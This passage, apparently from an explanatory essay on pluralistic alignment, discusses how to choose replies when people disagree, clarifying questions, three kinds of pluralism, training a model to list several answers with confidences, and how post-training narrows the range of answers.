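Otherwise the penalty can reject improvements that harm nobody. Suppose everyone rates one reply 2. Another reply gets a 2 from 90% of people and a 4 from the other 10%, perhaps because it includes a tip for wheelchair users. The second reply has an average of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations gives 1.96, which is below 2, so the system sends the first reply, even though it is worse for a tenth of people and better for nobody. Over many prompts, this would favour bland replies, much as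 pooled comparisons can favour medium-length summaries.

Penalising low ratings instead of spread avoids this mistake, because the second reply has no ratings below 2.

### Abstaining or asking a question

A system can also pass the case to a person. This works well when the model is uncertain, because the person may know the answer, but it helps less when people disagree. If 60% of people find a comment offensive and 40% don't, moderators will split the same way, and the decision will depend on who is on duty. A panel or a written policy would make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the rule for settling disagreements.

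A clarifying question can raise the average rating if it reveals which kind of user the system is talking to. In the A-or-B example, the best average without a question is 2. If the user's answer always reveals whether they would like A, the average rises to 2.95, so the question is worth asking if the annoyance of being asked lowers the rating by less than 0.95 points. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, users whose answers suggest they would like A would rate it 3.2 on average, and the rest would get B. The question would then raise the overall average by 0.55 points, to 2.55.

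The value of asking a question falls quickly if a good compromise exists. If everyone rated B 3.9, even a perfectly informative question would gain only 0.05 points, and most people would find it a nuisance. A question also gains nothing if people have no preference to report.

Doctors face the same choice when a patient's symptoms fit several diseases. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, which could mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor might order a blood count and a urine test before deciding. Until the results arrive, a list of both possibilities is more useful than one guess.

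### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when a user or developer asks for it.
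- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

If 60% of people want brisk advice before a presentation and 40% want sympathy, an Overton model might offer some of both. A steerable model gives whichever the user requests, and a distributional one gives brisk advice in 60% of its replies.

The third kind suits researchers simulating a survey but serves individual users poorly. A model that picks at random with these probabilities gives users what they want 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives brisk advice does so 60% of the time. The first kind makes replies longer and requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. It can also make a view held by 5% of people look as common as one held by 95%, unless the reply states how common each view is.

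### Training a model to list several answers

Puri and colleagues train a language model to write a list of answers with a confidence for each. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. For $K$ answers with confidences $q_i$, the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards finding more correct answers, and a separate rule requires the answers to differ. The second term penalises confidences that don't match how often such answers are correct.

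The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give three answers per problem. The tests cover medical cases with several accepted diagnoses per patient, trivia questions that have one correct answer but omit some of the information needed to find it, and programming tasks that allow different solutions. The table shows results for a version trained without confidences. Each cell gives the average number of correct answers in a set of three, then the accuracy of a single answer (the first one on a list).

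| Method | Medical | Trivia | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 / 50% | 0.17 / 19% | 0.98 / 29% |
| Trained on one answer, asked for a list | 0.67 / 42% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.95 / 35% |
| Trained on lists | 0.79 / 42% | 0.27 / 19% | 1.35 / 49% |

(The paper defines the first number as a share, but the programming results exceed 1, so it must be a count.)

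Models trained on lists gave more correct answers in all three tests. On the medical test, the lists took 43% fewer tokens than three separate replies, but single-answer accuracy fell by 8 points. Asking the ordinary model for a list lowered accuracy by the same amount, so the drop seems to come from answering in lists rather than from the training. A doctor who can act on only one diagnosis would be better off with the ordinary model.

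The confidences were well calibrated on the medical test, where the first answer's average calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.16 without the confidence reward. On trivia, the error was 0.31, while a model trained to give one answer with a confidence had an error of 0.13. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

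These tests concern facts, but the same reward could also work for preferences people disagree about. If $c_i$ records whether one randomly chosen person accepts the answer, the squared penalty is lowest on average when $q_i$ equals the share of people who accept it. The list would then show how popular each answer is, which a winner-takes-all loss leaves out. Puri and colleagues didn't test this.

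### Whether post-training narrows the answers

A model can list or sample several answers only if its training hasn't removed them. Training may remove them when the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model is weak. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy weights a reply with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose replies A and B start out equally likely and their rewards are their average ratings, 2 and 1.9. With $\beta=0.1$, the model sends A 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, it sends A more than 99.99% of the time, so training has almost removed B because of a difference that users would hardly notice.

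*GFlowRL* (2026) also describes reward maximisation as concentrating probability on the best-scoring answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the reverse KL divergence, which can favour a single peak. That explanation is incomplete for a model flexible enough to represent several peaks, because the target itself is narrow when $\beta$ is small.

If several answers have exactly the same reward, the best policy keeps their original proportions. In practice, training can still narrow the range of answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* argues that rewarding correct reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing the correct solutions to a few similar strategies.

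Puri and colleagues found evidence of narrowing in their medical test. Out of 30 answers per patient, the model trained on single answers gave about 4 different diagnoses on average, and the one trained on lists gave about 8. Part of the gap exists because lists have to contain different answers, but the extra diagnoses included more correct ones. Puri and colleagues also cite two studies in which training raised the accuracy of the first attempt but reduced the range of solutions, so the models did worse when allowed many attempts, and a third in which models without alignment training often did better on creative tasks.

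The broadest evidence comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including people's varied preferences and numbers drawn at random, and tested three families of models. Post-training helped models use knowledge and skills they already had, but it often made them worse at covering the range of valid answers, matching a given distribution, and adapting to examples that conflicted with their usual answers. A chatbot needs this last ability to learn an unusual user's taste from a few choices.

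They then trained models on samples from many distributions. On datasets held out of training, the resulting models often did better on these measures than both the original models and the ordinary post-trained versions. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from current training methods, rather than being an unavoidable result of training models to follow instructions.
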